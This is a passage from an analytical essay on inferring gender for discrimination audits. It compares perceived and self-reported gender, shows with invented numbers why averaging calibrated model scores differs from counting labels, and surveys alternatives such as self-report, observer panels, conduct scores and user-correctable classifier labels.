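Dong and Wang's case for validity depends on a distinction that Julia Serano, a trans writer, makes in *Whipping Girl* (2007). Traditional sexism ranks men and masculinity above women and femininity. Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, and includes hostility to trans and gay people. Trans women can face both at once, which Serano calls trans-misogyny.

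Much traditional sexism works through perceived gender. A man who harasses women in the street doesn't ask how they identify, so he may also harass a nonbinary person he takes for a woman. Similarly, the manager who refused Sam a promotion because women of Sam's age might become pregnant presumed that Sam was a woman. Sam would answer "nonbinary" on a staff survey, so a comparison of self-reported women and men would leave Sam's case out. A column for the gender that managers perceive would let the comparison include it.

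Perceived gender is much less useful for measuring oppositional sexism. Suppose an employer withdraws a job offer after learning that the applicant is trans. If she looks like other women, her perceived gender is recorded as female, and the audit counts her as a rejected woman without showing that she was rejected for being trans. Dong and Wang allow a partial exception, because people also suffer for looking nonconforming, whatever their identity, and an analyst could try to infer who looks nonconforming.

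An audit that compares only men and women can therefore miss discrimination. For example, a firm might hire 40 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. Of the women, 70 look conventionally feminine, and the firm hires 40 of these and none of the other 30. The audit would correctly show equal hiring rates for men and women, but it would be wrong to conclude that gender made no difference.

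Dong and Wang give four examples of how legitimacy and validity can come apart:

| Data | To measure discrimination by online recruiters | To measure pay differences |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported gender identity | Legitimate but invalid | Legitimate and valid |
| Perceived gender, inferred from photographs taken from the web | Illegitimate but valid | Illegitimate and invalid |

The last column fits awkwardly with the start of their own paper, which uses the US pay gap to show why researchers need gender data. If the table is right, guessing gender from photographs wouldn't supply that data. But the table may be too strict. The pay gap between people who identify as women and people who identify as men is different from the part of it that managers cause by underpaying people they take for women. Perceived gender is suitable for measuring that part, provided it records how the managers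 perceive their employees.

### Averaging scores instead of counting labels

Dong and Wang would permit imputation only where it brings a benefit that nobody could get by other reasonable means, such as matching records with a source in which people stated their own gender. An accurate measurement isn't enough of a benefit if nobody will act on it.

When analysts do infer gender, Dong and Wang also recommend defining the concept narrowly, for example as "perceived gender based on a résumé", because a cisgender woman called Alex might seem to be a man on paper and a woman in person. The inputs should match the concept. Dong and Wang prefer clothes, make-up and hairstyle to face shape, because people have more control over them and observers use them to judge gender. They want analysts to report results only for groups, and to calculate those results from a model's scores rather than from labels.

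A made-up numerical example illustrates the last point. An analyst has only the names of 100 engineers at a company and a model that scores each name from 0 (certainly a man) to 1 (certainly a woman).

| Type of name | Engineers | Score for "woman" | Labelled "woman" | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men's | 60 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 |
| Ambiguous | 30 | 0.40 | 0 | 12 |
| Mostly women's | 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 |
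| Total | 100 | | 10 | 24 |

With the usual threshold of 0.5, the analyst counts 10 women. Adding up the scores instead gives 24, which is right if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 40% of the people who score 0.40 are women, and likewise for every other score. The labels miss all 12 women with ambiguous names because anyone with such a name is more likely to be a man, and so is labeled as one.

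A model calibrated for one population may not be calibrated for another. A model trained on a national list of names might learn that 40% of people called Alex are women, when only 10% of the Alexes in an engineering company are. The company would then have 3 women with ambiguous names instead of 12, and 15 women in total. Averaging would still give 24, which is further from the truth than the 10 from counting labels.

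Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, found both problems in a commercial file of American voters. In North Carolina, they could compare the race a model inferred for 6.4 million voters with the race those voters had stated when they registered. Counting each voter under the most likely label gave 28.2% too few Black voters. Averaging the scores instead would have removed the 11.9 points of this shortfall that came from turning scores into labels, but not the 16.3 points that came from the scores themselves. Labelling only the voters about whom the model was confident, a common precaution, made the undercount worse.

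Pay gaps need more care than head counts. Suppose that men in the invented company earn $100,000 and women $85,000, and that the scores are calibrated. The analyst calculates average pay for women by weighting each engineer's salary by the score for "woman", and does the reverse for men. An engineer with an ambiguous name then counts as 0.4 of a woman and 0.6 of a man, which mixes the two groups' salaries. Women appear to earn 94% of what men earn, although the true figure is 85%. Counting labels gives 89%, which is closer. To recover the true gap, the analyst can fit a line to pay against the score:

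average pay = $100,000 − $15,000 × score

At a score of 1, this gives $85,000. But the method assumes that names are related to pay only through gender. If many engineers with ambiguous names are recent immigrants whom the company underpays for another reason, the line will be wrong. So the scores work well for estimating how many women there are, but they aren't enough to estimate how an employer treats them.

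Accurate labels can also fail when a study measures a relationship between people. *Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions* reports that predicting each person's category separately gave badly biased estimates of homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. The accuracy of those predictions did not reliably indicate how large the bias was. One cause is that errors can be correlated between connected people. Predicting directly whether a pair belongs to the same category avoided the bias.

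### Perceived by whom?

Dong and Wang say in a footnote that the model should usually learn how the person who might be discriminating perceives gender. To study hiring, they suggest asking recruiters what gender they infer from names or résumés, and training the model on their answers.

Recording perceived gender is workable, and it changes what counts as a mistake. The tool genderize.io misgendered 43% of Chinese women when Lockhart and colleagues compared its labels with the women's own answers. But an English-speaking recruiter who reads "Zhang Wei" may not be able to tell whether the applicant is a woman. In a study of that recruiter's behaviour, the correct entry would then be "can't tell", and both "male" and "female" would be errors. A tool's error rate against self-reports therefore doesn't show how well it measures perception. Gautam and colleagues found the reverse confusion in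 some tests of name-based tools, which were presented as measuring how well a tool identifies people's own gender but used annotators' guesses as the ground truth.

The answer is less satisfactory when no single person is responsible. Someone's salary after 20 years may reflect the decisions of a dozen managers, only some of whom knew the person was trans. Dong and Wang reply that structural discrimination is by definition widespread, which suggests that a common perception is enough. It is enough for people whom nearly everyone perceives alike, but not for Sam, whom the ticket clerk took for a man and most colleagues take for a woman. An auditor could at least record the disagreement, for example that six of ten recruiters answered "woman", instead of storing only the majority's answer.

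### Generated pictures, films and names

Dong and Wang consider three uses of imputation. Auditing image generators is the easiest to defend, because the pictures show no real people to misgender. They still worry that labelling such pictures reinforces norms about what men and women look like. They favour a less direct method, in which researchers generate reference pictures for different genders and check which cluster a new picture resembles. They admit that this probably still involves some gender prediction, because someone has to interpret the clusters.

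Films are harder, because the people on screen are real. Researchers have run face classifiers on film frame by frame to compare how long women and men appear. This can misgender actors, and it doesn't measure audiences' perceptions very well, because audiences also hear voices and the pronouns characters use for one another. One such study had a third label, "androgynous", but used it both for frames with people of several genders and for frames where the model was unsure. Dong and Wang think identifying the actors and reading their biographies or character descriptions would probably be more accurate. That would require facial recognition, which raises its own ethical problems.

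For names, they draw on Gautam and colleagues, one of whom is Keyes. Gautam and colleagues sort studies of names by how acceptable they are:

- Studying what a language model associates with a name is acceptable. A researcher may show, for example, that a model links "Marius" with the pronoun "he".
- Using invented people is marginally acceptable. A list of imaginary women's names misgenders nobody, but it does repeat the assumption that names reveal gender.
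- Drawing conclusions about real people's identities from their names alone is unacceptable. Counting authors called Madeleine and Marius can't show how many women work in a field unless someone asks them.

One argument against inferring gender from names is that the results can be inaccurate. Nicola and Andrea, for example, are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Averaging scores avoids having to either mislabel people with ambiguous names or drop them, but it doesn't solve the more basic problem that nobody can know a tool's error rate in a new setting without asking people there.

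The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Both reject inferring identity from a name, and both accept research on how people perceive names. They differ over whether fairness can justify harm to the people the method misrepresents. Gautam and colleagues refuse to accept that harm as a side effect, whereas Dong and Wang weigh it against the harm of leaving discrimination undetected. Dong and Wang cite a US consumer agency that used inferred race in 2013 to find disparities in car loans. Companies and politicians who wanted to weaken the agency attacked the method as statistically invalid. The case is a fair warning that opponents of regulation can use a blanket rule against imputation, but it doesn't show that the statistical criticisms were wrong.

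### What to record instead

An organisation that decides against guessing has several other options, and each suits a different account of gender.

| What to record | Account of gender it assumes | A use it suits |
|---|---|---|
| No gender | None | Selling a train ticket |
| People's own answers | Identity | Addressing users correctly |
| Perceived gender, from a named group of observers | Hierarchy, and sex category in the theory of doing gender | Testing recruiters for discrimination |
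| Visible details, such as long hair | None, though these are materials people use in doing gender | Describing a photograph to a blind person |
| A classifier's third label | Identity, as if it were visible | Hard to find one |
| A score for how typical someone's conduct is | Doing | Studying conformity |
| A guess that the user can correct | Identity, with perceived gender as a first guess | Improving a system that already guesses |

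Keyes advises designers to ask whether a product needs gender at all and, if it seems to, whether gender is what they want to know. A shop that wants to sell handbags can look at what customers have bought before. Airport scanners turned out not to need the label either. Without a record of gender, though, nobody can check for discrimination, and people who need to check may start guessing gender again. France collects no racial statistics, for example, and researchers there have used the country people's parents came from as a substitute.

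Recording people's own answers respects their identity and allows for any number of genders, but it doesn't show how others see them. Some people won't answer, and others misread the question, as probably happened in the English and Welsh census. But an analyst doesn't always need everyone's answer. If 500 randomly chosen engineers reply and 24% are women, the margin of error is about four percentage points, without guessing anyone's gender. The estimate will be off if women are more or less likely than men to reply. The same replies could also help check a model's calibration.

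Recording the gender that named observers perceive is the best choice for studying how a particular group treats people. It costs more than an off-the-shelf classifier because someone has to find and pay the observers. If they are recruiters, their answers may not apply to other employers or in ten years' time. The answers also create a written record of people being misgendered, which is a good reason to keep them out of personnel files.

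**Visible details.** Most of the blind participants in Bennett and colleagues' interviews accepted descriptions of hair and clothes for people whose identity the describer didn't know. Recording these details works less well for measuring inequality. If an image generator gives nine out of ten managers short hair, few people will care unless they read "short hair" as "men". Dong and Wang point out that an analyst who uses hair length this way is still predicting gender.

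When a classifier has "nonbinary" as a third label, that label means only that a picture resembles certain training pictures. Wu and colleagues assembled a dataset of 67 people, with 24 listed as nonbinary, 16 as genderfluid, 4 as agender and the rest under six other terms. The classifier merged them all into one class. It did no worse on men and women than the two-label version, so adding a third label needn't reduce accuracy for them. But Wu and colleagues admit that some people reject gender labels entirely, and no extra class can be correct for those people.

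**A score for typical conduct.** People rate themselves on the femininity and masculinity scales used in surveys. *Networks Beyond Categories* (2025), a study in *Sociological Methods & Research*, inferred a score from conduct instead. Using a large US survey of teenagers from 1994 and 1995, it trained a model to tell boys from girls by their answers to 21 questions about behaviour and attitudes. The most informative answers concerned crying, playing sport and playing video games. The study then applied the model to 3,527 pupils at 14 other schools. Scores ran from 0, for answers typical of girls, to 1, for answers typical of boys. A score near 0.5 meant the model could not confidently classify the pupil as either.

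The study treated a boy with a score of 0.2 as a boy whose conduct differed from what people expected of boys, whereas an engineer would call him a classification error. It found that pupils with similar scores were more likely to be friends, even after it allowed for their gender category, age, parents' education, shared activities and mutual friends. Similar scores also partly explained why boys tended to befriend boys and girls to befriend girls. A male/female column would have shown that tendency but not that similar scores contributed to it.

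This score comes closest of all the options to the theory of doing gender, because it measures conduct against the norms for a category. It still depends on the two categories, since the model learned what "typical" means from pupils sorted into boys and girls in the 1990s. It has only one dimension, so a pupil who cries often and plays a lot of sport may get the same middling score as one who does neither. It also leaves out accountability, because it shows how pupils said they behaved but not how anyone judged them for it. Friends may also have become more alike after they met.

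**A guess that the user can correct.** In everyday life, people can object when someone misgenders them. Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting users of gender classifiers do the same. Their system analyses a photograph, shows the user its label and waits five seconds. The user can replace the label by typing "man", "woman" or "non-binary", and that answer is final. If the user does nothing, the system keeps its label. They have built only a preliminary prototype and report no trial with users.

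Giving users the final say on their gender label causes a problem when the label brings an advantage. For example, a man could declare himself a woman to get a parking space reserved for women. Quaresmini and Zanotti respond that nobody should use gender classifiers to decide who gets a service or benefit. This rule is sensible whether or not users can correct their labels. It would exclude Giggle's selfie check but allow an online clothes shop to use a classifier to choose which section to show first.

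The most awkward objection to Quaresmini and Zanotti's design is that the system could just ask people their gender. They raise this objection and largely concede that their design is slower and less automatic than an ordinary classifier. They answer that fairness is worth the loss, but asking would be at least as fair, and faster. They also argue that corrections, collected with consent, could make training data more inclusive, and they expect accuracy for nonbinary people to rise from zero as these corrections come in. That seems optimistic, since nonbinary people don't share an appearance that a model could learn.

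The people whom classifiers already serve worst would also have to do the correcting. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 people, the classifier misgendered 12, all of them trans or nonbinary, and only they would have to correct it. Anyone who missed the five-second limit would stay misgendered. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a survey in which 59% of nonbinary respondents said other people misgendered them every day, and acknowledge that asking marginalised people to do the correcting may be unjust. If a form asked for gender instead, all 1,000 people would have to answer the same question.
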